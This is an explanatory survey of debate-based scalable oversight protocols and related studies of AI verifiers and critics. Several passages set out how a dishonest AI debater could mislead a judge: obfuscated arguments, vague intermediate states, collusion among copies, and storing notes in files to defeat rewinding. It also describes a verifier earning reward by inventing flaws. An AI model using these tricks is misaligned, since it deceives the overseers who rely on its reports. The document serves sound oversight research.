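Letting the questioner choose among ten answers is also risky. Suppose an honest debater's copy gives a careless answer 5% of the time. The chance of at least one careless answer in ten is then about 40%, and a dishonest questioner could show the judge only that one. A judge who saw all ten answers would be harder to mislead but would have more to read.

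The experiments could only imitate this method, since nobody can save a copy of a person. In one version, a debater who received an unexpected answer could return to the point where the opponent first made the statement. The opponent then settled on an answer, and the debate resumed from there. This relied on good faith, because a debater who was losing could keep asking to go back. In another version, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement answered the question. That gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

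Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several debates, but they did not publish a comparison of judges' accuracy with and without it. Their experiments give much clearer evidence that dishonest people can exploit ambiguity than that cross-examination solves the problem.

Training might bring problems that did not arise with people. A dishonest debater does best if its copies agree with one another but its opponent, another copy of the same model, cannot predict them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move but cannot secretly agree on one. The researchers think this game has no equilibrium, so debaters might keep changing their behaviour instead of settling on honesty.

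### From PSPACE to NEXP

Optimal play in an ordinary debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends this to NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time. NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP, and it contains EXP and PSPACE.

Suppose Alice claims that a map with 2¹⁰⁰ regions can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A short program determines which regions are neighbours, but Alice could never write down the whole colouring. In an ordinary debate, Bob could ask her for the colour of one region and then of its neighbour, but Alice would hear both questions and could name two different colours.

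With cross-examination, Bob questions two separate copies of Alice, both saved when she made her claim, and asks each for the colour of one region. Neither copy receives the other's question, so their answers must come from a colouring that was fixed in advance. If Alice is wrong, every colouring has at least one pair of neighbouring regions with the same colour. Bob, who has unlimited computing power in this theory, finds such a pair and asks about those two regions. The judge only has to confirm that the regions are neighbours and compare their colours.

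If Alice is right, her copies can all use the same valid colouring, for example the first one in alphabetical order, and Bob will find no neighbouring regions with the same colour. If a dishonest Alice's copies answer at random, Bob can keep asking them about the same region until he gets two different colours.

When debaters take turns, a liar can adapt its story to each new question. Cross-examination prevents this while still letting the honest debater use the whole debate to choose its questions.

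The same method helps when debaters settle a dispute about a long computation by repeatedly halving it. The state at the midpoint may contain far more data than the judge can read, so a liar can describe it vaguely, in words that fit the first half under one reading and the second half under another, as with "the iceberg". Questioning earlier copies commits the liar to every detail of every intermediate state. The honest debater can then narrow the dispute to a single step, and the judge reads only the few details that step uses.

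This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the result leaves open whether real models could carry out such a protocol, and whether limited computing power would favour the dishonest side.

Barnes and Christiano had already become pessimistic, concluding that if debaters can do only what an algorithm can do in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This class is like NP, except that the algorithm checking the proof may make random choices. They had hoped that capable models would find shortcuts through arguments too long for people to follow. But a model may know an answer from experience and still be unable to find the flaw in an unfamiliar argument against it. Questioning a copy does not help if the copy cannot find the flaw either. AISI,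 the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists how to add cross-examination to a newer protocol designed to avoid obfuscated arguments as an open problem.

### Rewinding a single AI

Restoring an AI to an earlier state can also be useful when it has no opponent. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which a verifier questions one AI, restores it to a saved state and questions it again. The verifier acts as the judge and may be a person or a weaker AI.

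Guan and colleagues object that debate needs one side to argue for the truth, but oversight matters most when developers do not know whether they can trust any of their models. Supporters of debate expect competition to produce an honest side, but it will not do so if the debaters collude or share a blind spot. Chen, Kalai and Xi had already removed the opponent in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), but their verifier had to do substantially more work than a judge in a debate.

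The protocol checks computations that rely on an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings the verifier cannot inspect. An oracle could be a database or an expert's judgment. For example, a model might read hundreds of pages of a company's records and report which laws the company has broken. An expert could judge any one passage, but paying the expert to read everything would be too expensive. The protocol works roughly as follows:

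1. The AI carries out the computation and produces a record of every oracle answer and intermediate result. It encodes the record so that any two different records would differ in many places.
2. The verifier saves the AI's state.
3. The verifier asks for one small piece of the record, restores the saved state, asks for another piece, and so on.
4. The verifier uses these pieces, and some further exchanges with the AI, to check that the record describes a valid computation leading to the claimed output.
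5. The verifier picks some of the recorded oracle answers at random and checks them against the real oracle.

An AI that remembered the earlier questions could make up each piece of the record to fit the pieces it had already given. Rewinding the AI to an earlier copy before each question prevents this, because its answer can then depend only on the current question. The record is as fixed as if the AI had handed over all of it, even though the verifier reads only a little. Practical proof systems, such as those used in blockchains, get this effect from cryptography. When Guan and colleagues replaced the cryptography in one such system with rewinding, the AI's side of the work ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster.

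#### Why the computation has to be robust

The random checks work only if the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same even if some fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To support a false output with a valid-looking computation, the AI then has to falsify more than that fraction. If ε is 0.3, a random check has less than a 70% chance of missing the falsified answers, and ten checks have less than a 3% chance of all missing them. The number of checks needed depends on ε and on how certain the verifier wants to be, but hardly on the size of the computation.

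A vote with a large margin is robust, because changing a few ballots does not change the winner. A legal contract may not be robust, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras mention companies and governments that lost millions because of misplaced commas. If one answer can change the result, a verifier who samples answers at random will probably miss it.

#### The handwritten digits again

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol's efficiency on the MNIST digits that Irving and colleagues had used in 2018. The oracle was a classifier that, like the judge in that experiment, guessed a digit from six pixels. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and accepted a proposed digit if more than half of the guesses matched it.

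The number of guesses ranged from 256 (2⁸) to about 67 million (2²⁶). The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries overall, and between 74 and 80 at every size. The risk of accepting a false result was at most about one in a trillion. Not counting the oracle's own work, the verifier became faster than direct computation at around seven million guesses, and at the largest size it took about an eighth of the time. The AI's side took about 60 times as long as direct computation.

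These figures show that the amount of checking can stay almost constant as a computation grows, but this task did not need the protocol. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could have estimated the majority from about as many random guesses, without questioning an AI. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to decide what to ask next. The researchers also chose 50 images for which the smallest computation was robust enough, so the experiment does not show how often real tasks are robust.

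#### No memory outside the saved state

The guarantee fails if the AI can store information somewhere that the verifier does not restore. An AI agent that can write to a file could record each question and its answer, read the notes after the restore and adjust its story. The verifier therefore has to control the machine the AI runs on and restore everything the AI can read, including any files. A developer testing its own model might manage this, but a customer who reaches the model over the internet has to trust the company that runs it. Cross-examination in a debate needs the same precaution, because the earlier copy of a debater must not be able to read notes from later in the debate.

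Guan and colleagues assume that saving and restoring a debater takes no resources. But restoring a real model requires copying its state, and their protocol does this before every question about the record.

#### Random checks or an opponent

An opponent who knows where an argument goes wrong can take the judge straight to the mistake, even if it is the only one. Random checks can easily miss a lone mistake. In the largest MNIST computation, if only one answer were false, 80 checks would have had about one chance in 840,000 of finding it. So rewinding one AI removes the need for an honest opponent only in computations where a few errors do not matter.

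Debate can run into the same restriction. Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that when neither debater knows where the flaw is, they can only search for it at random. A judge can then trust an argument only if it is short enough for the search to find a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make its conclusion wrong.

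## One full written argument and a single challenge

If an opponent can show the judge exactly where a mistake is, a debate may need only one challenge. Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice wins if the step is sound, and Bob wins if it isn't. Alice can't adapt her argument to Bob's objection, because she committed to every detail before hearing it.

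Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this pattern in 2023 as the simplest form of what they call doubly-efficient debate.

### Debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest debater might need exponentially many steps to work out its winning reply, too many for any real AI system. In a doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem once, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited power. The protocol must also be efficient for the judge, so the number of human judgements cannot grow with the length of the argument.

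Suppose a researcher asks Alice to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher tells her to search the literature, leave out studies with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results. Alice records what she did with each study, predicting what a human expert would say about it. Bob reads everything and objects to one exclusion. A person then looks at only that study, even if the review covers 500.

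The proof that this works is short. If Alice's answer is right, she can write out the correct steps, and Bob has no error to point to. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, because correct steps would have led to the right answer. Bob finds the wrong step by doing the work himself.

Computer scientists already had ways for a powerful machine to prove the result of a long computation to a much weaker one. But these methods need a precise mathematical description of every step, and no such description exists for human judgement.

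People also disagree with each other, so a second version of the protocol has Alice state how likely a rater is to say yes, for example a 75% chance that a rater would call a study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge polls raters, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%.

The argument still can't continue without a definite answer, and Alice must not be free to choose it. Each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Because 0.3 is below 0.75, the study counts as flawed. The outcome is random as long as one debater is honest. This blocks the trick with the simulated price that Irving and colleagues could not rule out in 2018.

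The number of ratings is constant in theory, but it may be large. It depends on a factor K, which measures how strongly small shifts in people's answers can affect the final result. Even when K is 1, the published formula gives about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though a tighter analysis would probably give a far lower number. The number grows with the square of K, so the method saves nothing if small shifts add up over a long argument.

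### The price is a complete argument

Alice has to write an argument in which a person could, in principle, check every step. But an AI system might reach its answer using patterns it learned in training and have no such argument.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a blog post about the 2023 paper, concedes that this can make the method useless in practice. A step that is obvious to an AI system may take many steps to justify to a person. If the length of the human version is the square of the AI version's, 10,000 steps become 100 million. Alice could write the short version and expand only the step Bob disputes, but then the debaters may not know which step to expand, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

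Turn-taking can reduce how much the debaters write. The 2023 paper also includes a version with repeated halving, as in the prime-counting debate, where Alice writes about 20 snapshots of a million-step computation instead of every step. Both methods need only one human judgement, but with halving the judge has to read every snapshot in full, and a snapshot may be large. Both debaters still have to carry out the whole computation to know what to say.

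### Counting the bits a judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's work by debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays well. The measure does not include the transcript's total length.

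They describe a yes-or-no problem as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from the question to the answer. Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0, and Bob claims that it outputs 1.

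#### Taking turns costs the depth plus one

Suppose the layers alternate between AND and OR gates, with an AND gate at the output. The debaters walk back from the output towards the question:

1. At an AND gate, Alice picks one of the two inputs and claims it is 0. If the gate's output really is 0, at least one input is 0, so she can pick a true one.
2. At an OR gate, Bob picks an input and claims it is 1. If the gate's output really is 1, he can pick a true one.
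3. The walk ends at a bit of the question, which the judge reads. If it is 0, Alice wins, and if it is 1, Bob wins.

If Alice is right, the walk stays on gates that output 0. She picks an input that is 0 at each AND gate, and when an OR gate outputs 0, both of its inputs are 0, so Bob can only pick a 0. The same reasoning applies to Bob when he is right.

The judge reads one bit for each left-or-right choice and one bit of the question. For example, the circuit (a OR b) AND (c OR d) outputs 0 when a is 1 and the rest are 0. Alice picks the second OR gate, and Bob has to choose between c and d, which are both 0. The judge has read three bits, one more than the circuit's depth of two.

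#### One pointer costs log₂(size) plus three

In the other method, Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or points to the final gate if Alice has written 1 there. The judge reads:

- the number of the gate, which takes log₂(size) bits
- the output Alice wrote for that gate, which takes one bit
- the gate's two inputs, which take two bits.

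The judge can read the question, so Alice cannot misstate an input that comes straight from it. If the true output is 1, she cannot write 0 as the final output without breaking some gate's rule. If the true output is 0, she can fill in every gate correctly, and Bob has no winning choice.

For a circuit of about a million gates, the gate's number takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The judge reads 23 bits in all, whatever the shape of the circuit. Under turn-taking, the shape matters a great deal:

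| Circuit with about a million gates | Depth | Bits read when debaters take turns | Bits read with one pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranged like a knockout tournament | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| 1,024 layers of 1,024 gates | 1,024 | 1,025 | 23 |
| A single chain | 1,048,576 | 1,048,577 | 23 |

When the circuit is shallow, turn-taking requires slightly less work from the judge and far less writing, 20 bits instead of about a million. When the circuit is deep, the full written argument saves the judge almost all of the work.

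#### Adding a pointer to an ordinary debate

The main theorem of the 2026 paper is that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE, except that the judge may also consult a table of advice that depends on the question's length but not its content. So if an efficient judge can settle a problem by reading a whole debate, another judge can settle it by reading very little.

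The debaters first hold an ordinary alternating debate. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, how the original judge would have processed the transcript, and Bob points to a gate he says is wrong. The new judge checks only that gate, so it doesn't have to read the transcript, but the debaters still need the earlier turns to explore the problem.

The theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues does not quite support their conclusion that about 20 queries are enough for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem is. Twenty is roughly the minimum for any problem whose answer can depend on every bit of the question, because a judge who reads 20 bits, using each to decide where to look next, can reach only about a million different positions. The upper limit depends on how large a circuit the original judge needs. It is still very small, at 43 bits for a circuit with n² gates and 63 for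 one with n³.

### A bit is not a minute of understanding

The number of bits in an argument doesn't measure how long a person needs to understand it. The 20 bits that name a gate take the judge almost no effort to read, whereas one step of a legal argument might take an hour to understand. A clause in a contract may depend on definitions in five other places, which the judge also has to read. The 2023 protocol handles such dependencies by having Bob list the other parts of the transcript that the disputed step uses. The judge's work then depends on how self-contained Alice can make each step, and the theory doesn't cover how she does this.

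The 2026 results also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. This matters little for the circuit of a million gates, which any laptop can evaluate, but for the hardest problems in PSPACE, finding the right moves in the alternating debate could take exponentially long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem, along with whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

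Bob also has to point to exactly the right place. If Alice gets gate 7 wrong, many later gates may have false outputs that follow correctly from their false inputs. If Bob points to one of those, he loses, even though Alice's answer is wrong.

### How well models find and check mistakes

Checking an alleged mistake seems easier than judging a whole solution. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, gave the same model, gpt-oss-120b, both tasks on research-level mathematics. They measured how well its scores separated good cases from bad ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for single alleged errors.

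Their full system divides a solution into smaller and smaller pieces, looks for errors in each, and has a separate validator check every alleged error. When allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid solutions, the system caught 58.0% of the invalid ones, compared with 35.9% for a vote among 16 judgements of the whole solution. The other 42% of invalid solutions got through because either the search or the validator failed.

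Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested whether models reject a bad proof for the right reason. Mathematicians checked 888 proofs written by AI models and marked any errors. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its explanation and the location it gave for the error matched the mathematicians' annotations in only 55.1%. The best model on this stricter measure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 55.8%. If Bob were that model, a judge who checks only the place he names would get little help with the other 44% of invalid proofs, though newer models may do better.

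The same study gives a reason to worry about self-play, where Bob is a copy of Alice. GPT-5.5 made few reasoning errors in its own proofs but often missed such errors in proofs it was checking. However, models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more invalid proofs, so the two skills are related.

### Training a critic, and a critic of the critic

The Chinese company DeepSeek has trained models with a method that *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls "debate-like". In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, where there may be no final answer to check. They first trained a verifier, which lists the problems in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to an expert's.

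The verifier could still collect the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's critiques and used these ratings to train a second critic, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the alleged problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the verifier could lose its whole reward for inventing a flaw.

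The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier itself measured this improvement, so some of it may come from the verifier learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly.

The model that writes the proofs also learned to criticise its own work. Its proof accounts for 76% of the reward and its assessment of the proof for 24%. A model that writes a worthless proof earns 24% of the full reward if it admits this and explains why accurately, but nothing if it says the proof is perfect.

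The two critics eventually took over labelling new proofs. The verifier examined each proof several times, and the meta-verifier voted on every problem the verifier reported. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier upheld enough critiques, and full marks if it upheld none. Proofs between these two cases were sent to experts or dropped from the data set. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks found that its labels agreed well with the experts' judgments.

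The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model generated 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each proof, then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds.

The method differs from debate in two ways. DeepSeek's verifier is rewarded for agreeing with the labels, whereas Bob is rewarded for defeating Alice. The meta-verifier also reads the whole proof along with the critique, although it doesn't have to search for errors itself.

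Shao and colleagues did not report how much the meta-verifier contributed to the competition results. Kong and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training one verifier only to reach the right verdict and another to give good reasons as well. In a small test of 94 proofs, the second caught 72.1% of the invalid ones and the first caught 67.3%. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a more limited use of the idea, in which critiques of critiques serve only as training examples and are not used when the finished system solves problems.

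People may find this second level of criticism easier to judge than the original work. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that each level shifts attention from details to general principles and gives people something to compare. Its experiments with AI models alone were less encouraging, so the paper recommends training models to identify the critical error rather than merely add up earlier judgements.

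### Mistakes that do not change the answer

In the theory, Alice loses the debate if any step in her argument is wrong. But a long argument can contain a mistake and still reach a true conclusion. Nie and colleagues used their system to review 11 papers from OpenAI that each claimed to solve a central mathematical problem. It found a mistake in every paper, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions all still held after correction. Under this rule, Alice would have lost all 11 debates while defending true claims.

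Longer arguments make this worse. If Alice makes one slip in every 100,000 steps, an argument of a million steps has about one chance in 22,000 of being flawless. If Bob could find any slip, he would win almost every debate, and his wins would be very weak evidence about whether Alice's answer was right.

The judge can instead ask whether the mistake matters. DeepSeek's verifier gives half marks to proofs with minor errors, and Nie and colleagues' validator sorts alleged errors into invented, minor and substantial. Models often get this distinction wrong. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in Kong and colleagues' test, 94 of them because it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a serious error. The judge also has to read more, because whether a mistake matters depends on how it affects the rest of the argument. Nie and colleagues therefore show their validator the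 whole solution, so it loses the judge's main advantage in the theory, which is not having to read the whole argument.

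## Splitting a claim into parts and debating only one of them

When debaters write out a full argument, the judge can skip most of it, but the debaters may have to write millions of steps. Recursive debate aims to reduce the debaters' work too. One debater splits a claim into parts, the debate moves to one of them, and the splitting continues until the judge can check what remains. The prime-counting debate and OpenAI's 2020 rules for debates between people both worked this way.

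*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large software change. Its opponent objects that one function returns a wrong value, and the system traces the function step by step. The opponent disputes a step that calls a library. The system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent answers that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge only has to look up which version is in use, without reading the rest of the code.

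The opponent in this example knows where to look. Recursive debate can fail when nobody does.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct an obfuscated argument, meaning one whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate. They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know RSA-2048 isn't prime.

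Suppose Alice falsely claims that a large number is prime. She splits the possible factors into those below some number X and those above it, and claims that neither range contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without learning something about where the factors are, and there is no publicly known efficient way to do that. He has to guess, and Alice then splits the range he picks. If only one half contains a factor each time, his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. The debate almost always ends on a range with no factors, so the judge finds Alice's last claim true and she wins.

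Bob could make his own argument that a reliable test shows the number is not prime. Alice can reply that his proof contains a mistake, though she can't say where. Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would defeat debate, because Bob might convince the judge that a mistake in his short proof would be easy to find. They are more worried about a general method that works for almost any subject.

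To defend a false claim F, Alice picks another claim A that has about a 50% chance of being true. She then argues for two parts:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one part is false. If A is false, the first part is false and the second is true, because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. If A is true, the second part is false. Alice can split each part again in the same way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and even Alice doesn't know which one.

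Barnes and Christiano built arguments of this kind for all the physics puzzles they studied. At the early branches, they could not tell which half contained the mistake, and they knew of no easy way to find it other than reading every claim. They did not systematically test whether other experts could do better.

Honest arguments can look much the same. Two were partly written out for comparison, and there were already about 30 claims with less than half of the argument complete. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between 96% and almost 100% probability. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a small point in physics.

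Whether a long argument is true or obfuscated, the judge sees one debater vouch for it while the other says it must contain an error somewhere. If the judge accepts that objection without being shown where the error is, a liar can use it to defeat any long, true argument. If the judge requires the objector to locate the error, a liar can win with an obfuscated argument.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

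Prover-estimator debate changes what Bob has to do. He no longer looks for the flaw but estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to find fault with his estimates. In the version of July 2026, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
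3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts.
4. An agreed rule turns these probabilities into a new estimate for the claim. If it differs from the earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains points, on average in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
5. Alice picks a part, and the debate returns to step 2 with that part as the claim.
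6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. The verdict takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

Alice also receives a small reward at the start. The more probable Bob thinks her answer is, the larger this reward is on average. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

#### Why Bob can win without finding the flaw

Suppose Alice again claims that a number is prime when both debaters know it isn't. She splits the possible factors into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor, and neither debater knows which. Bob says there is no chance the number is prime. He then says that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it, so each has a 90% chance of containing none. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them.

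She now picks a range, which we assume the judge can check. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points in the nine cases out of ten where the range contains no factor and loses 0.9 points in the tenth, so on average she gains nothing. The same is true if she says that 90% is too high. She can come out ahead on average only if she knows better than Bob where the factor is. Her starting reward is also zero, because Bob gave her answer no chance of being right.

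Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this more generally. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy whose probabilities she can tell apart from the truth by at most a small margin on average. Bob needs only a limited multiple of Alice's computation, but the bound on that multiple grows about eightfold with each extra part in a split, because he has to consider every combination of parts. Alice can therefore split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

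The proof also doesn't give developers a way to find Bob's strategy, because it constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the right answers, which nobody has. Training would have to find something similar by other means. The debaters must also be about equally capable, as in the 2018 proposal. Irving confirms this requirement in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025).

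#### Why a true argument has to be stable

The example illustrates the protocol's soundness, meaning that Alice cannot do well by giving wrong answers. A protocol also needs completeness, meaning that Alice can do well when she is right, whatever Bob does. Prover-estimator debate is sound for any argument but complete only for arguments whose conclusions are not too sensitive to small changes in their parts.

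Suppose Alice makes a true claim that depends on 100 parts all being true. Bob falsely says that the claim has no chance of being true. To stay consistent, he says that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Whichever part Alice picks, the probability he gives it is wrong by only one percentage point, so she gains very little by exposing him.

Now suppose the claim needs support from a majority of 99 papers, and 66 support it. To deny the claim, Bob has to pretend that at least 17 of the 66 do not. His estimates for the supporting papers must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on average, and Alice can pick the paper where his error is largest.

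Stability measures this difference. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. For a majority vote with two thirds in favour, ρ is 4, and for a claim that needs all 100 of its parts to be true, ρ is 100. Since Bob can shrink his error by up to a factor of ρ at each level, the possible rewards grow by the same factor. Alice's gain when she finally exposes him therefore outweighs her earlier losses.

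The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem. That definition used the probability of each part given the answers to other parts, whereas the corrected version uses the probability of each part taken alone. In the example with ten ranges, Bob gives the tenth range a 90% chance of containing no factor when taken alone, but a 0% chance if the other nine contain none. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and joined the paper as authors.

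#### What the theorem promises

An honest Alice with a stable argument, who can answer every part correctly, expects a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. A dishonest Alice expects at most that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus an error that Bob can shrink by using more computation. Honesty therefore has the higher expected payoff, though the difference may be small. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average of only 1/256 of a point, while the judge's final decision alone can change her payoff by up to one point, so training would have to detect a small advantage in noisy results.

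The guarantee holds at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (Alice) commits to a strategy and the other (Bob) chooses the best response to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. If the conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice answers nearly all of them correctly at equilibrium, though the theorem doesn't guarantee the right verdict on any particular question.

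### Sampling one part

In October 2026, the three researchers who had corrected the error published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into parts and states which are true. Bob then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks one part for the debate to continue on. At the last level, the judge checks Alice's answer to the remaining claim.

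Suppose that a claim needs the support of a majority of published papers, and Alice says that two thirds support it. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misreported, since otherwise they would still form a majority. Those papers make up at least a quarter of the two thirds she counts as support:

(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

If Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie, even if he has no idea which ones she misreported.

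If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single false report would change the result. A random pick would find it only one time in 50, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. Under the new rules, he can point out that the argument is too sensitive and win at once.

#### Measuring sensitivity

The protocol uses fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory, to measure how easily errors could change a conclusion. Bob gives each part a weight, so that any set of parts whose errors would together overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all parts that meets this condition. Bob then picks a part at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

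For example, suppose that a conclusion requires the data to be genuine and a majority of 99 analyses to support it, and Alice says that 66 do. Fake data would overturn the conclusion, and so would errors in any 17 of the 66 analyses. Bob gives the data a weight of 1 and each of the 66 analyses a weight of 1/17. The weights total about 4.9, so he picks the data about a fifth of the time and an analysis otherwise. If the data is fake or at least 17 of the analyses are wrong, he has at least a 1 in 4.9 chance of picking a faulty part.

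This quantity is the same as the ρ in the corrected definition of stability, so the two protocols work for the same class of problems. It also generalises the robustness condition in Chen, Kalai and Xi's protocol, which has no opponent. For example, if a result stays the same when any 30% of the answers behind it change, its sensitivity is at most about 3.3.

#### What the sampling costs

If Alice's answer is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part at each level, so his chance of catching her over d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. Checking the whole argument would mean examining q^d final claims, where each split has q parts.

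Splitting each claim into 99 parts, over three levels, produces 970,299 final claims. If ρ is 4, a single debate exposes a false answer at least one time in 64, so about 190 debates expose it with 95% probability. The judge checks one claim per debate, or about 190 claims instead of 970,299.

The difference in reward between honesty and lying is also small in training. With these numbers, an honest Alice wins every debate, and a liar might win 63 out of 64. Bob can do better if he recognises the false part and picks it. Letting him choose doesn't hurt an honest Alice, because she wins whichever part he picks.

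*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that random sampling is close to the best that any protocol of this kind can do. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgements to reach a verdict with an error rate of ε. With three levels (d = 3), ρ = 4 and an error rate of 5%, that is at least 58 judgements. Bob can make many of these himself by predicting what a person would say. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgement, but the debaters must work through all q^d claims.

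This limit assumes that the debaters can learn about human judgement only through questions and answers. Some classical proof systems do much better, but they need the kind of exact description that human judgement lacks. The researchers leave open whether Bob's own ability to solve the problem could help him get past the limit.

### Comparing the two protocols

| | Prover-estimator debate | Fractional block sensitivity debate |
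|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next part | Alice | Bob, at random if he does not know where the error is |
| What Bob needs | Probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth | An understanding of how much each part matters |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg: Bob's strategy depends on Alice's | Dominant strategy: honest play is best whatever the opponent does |
| Guarantee | Right answers to most questions | A reliable verdict on each question, after enough debates |
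| What the judge checks at the end | One small claim per debate | One small claim per debate |

The October protocol has the stronger guarantee and requires less of Bob, who can follow the same procedure against every opponent. In prover-estimator debate, he may have to change his strategy whenever Alice changes hers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* predicts that a fixed procedure will make training more stable, but doesn't test this experimentally.

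The judge does slightly more than the last row shows. Someone has to confirm that the parts, if true, would establish the claim. The October protocol assumes that a person can easily verify this, and Alice loses if she proposes an invalid split. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 description of prover-estimator debate, the judge also compares Bob's old and new estimates in every round.

### True arguments that these rules reject

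Both protocols avoid obfuscated arguments by rejecting any argument in which a few errors could change the conclusion. Even if 50 of 99 papers do support a claim, an honest Alice cannot win with that argument. She needs a more stable one, such as several independent lines of evidence for the same conclusion. Training should encourage her to look for a stable argument, since one is enough, but it may not exist.

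The limit most clearly rules out mathematical proofs, because every step has to be right. Suppose Alice splits a 1,024-step proof in half, then keeps halving the disputed part. Each split has a sensitivity of 2, because both halves must be correct. After ten levels, ρ^d is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, the same as the number of steps. Developers could allow such arguments by setting the limit at 2, but Bob would then be no better off than if he picked steps at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical parts in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and using debate for the rest.

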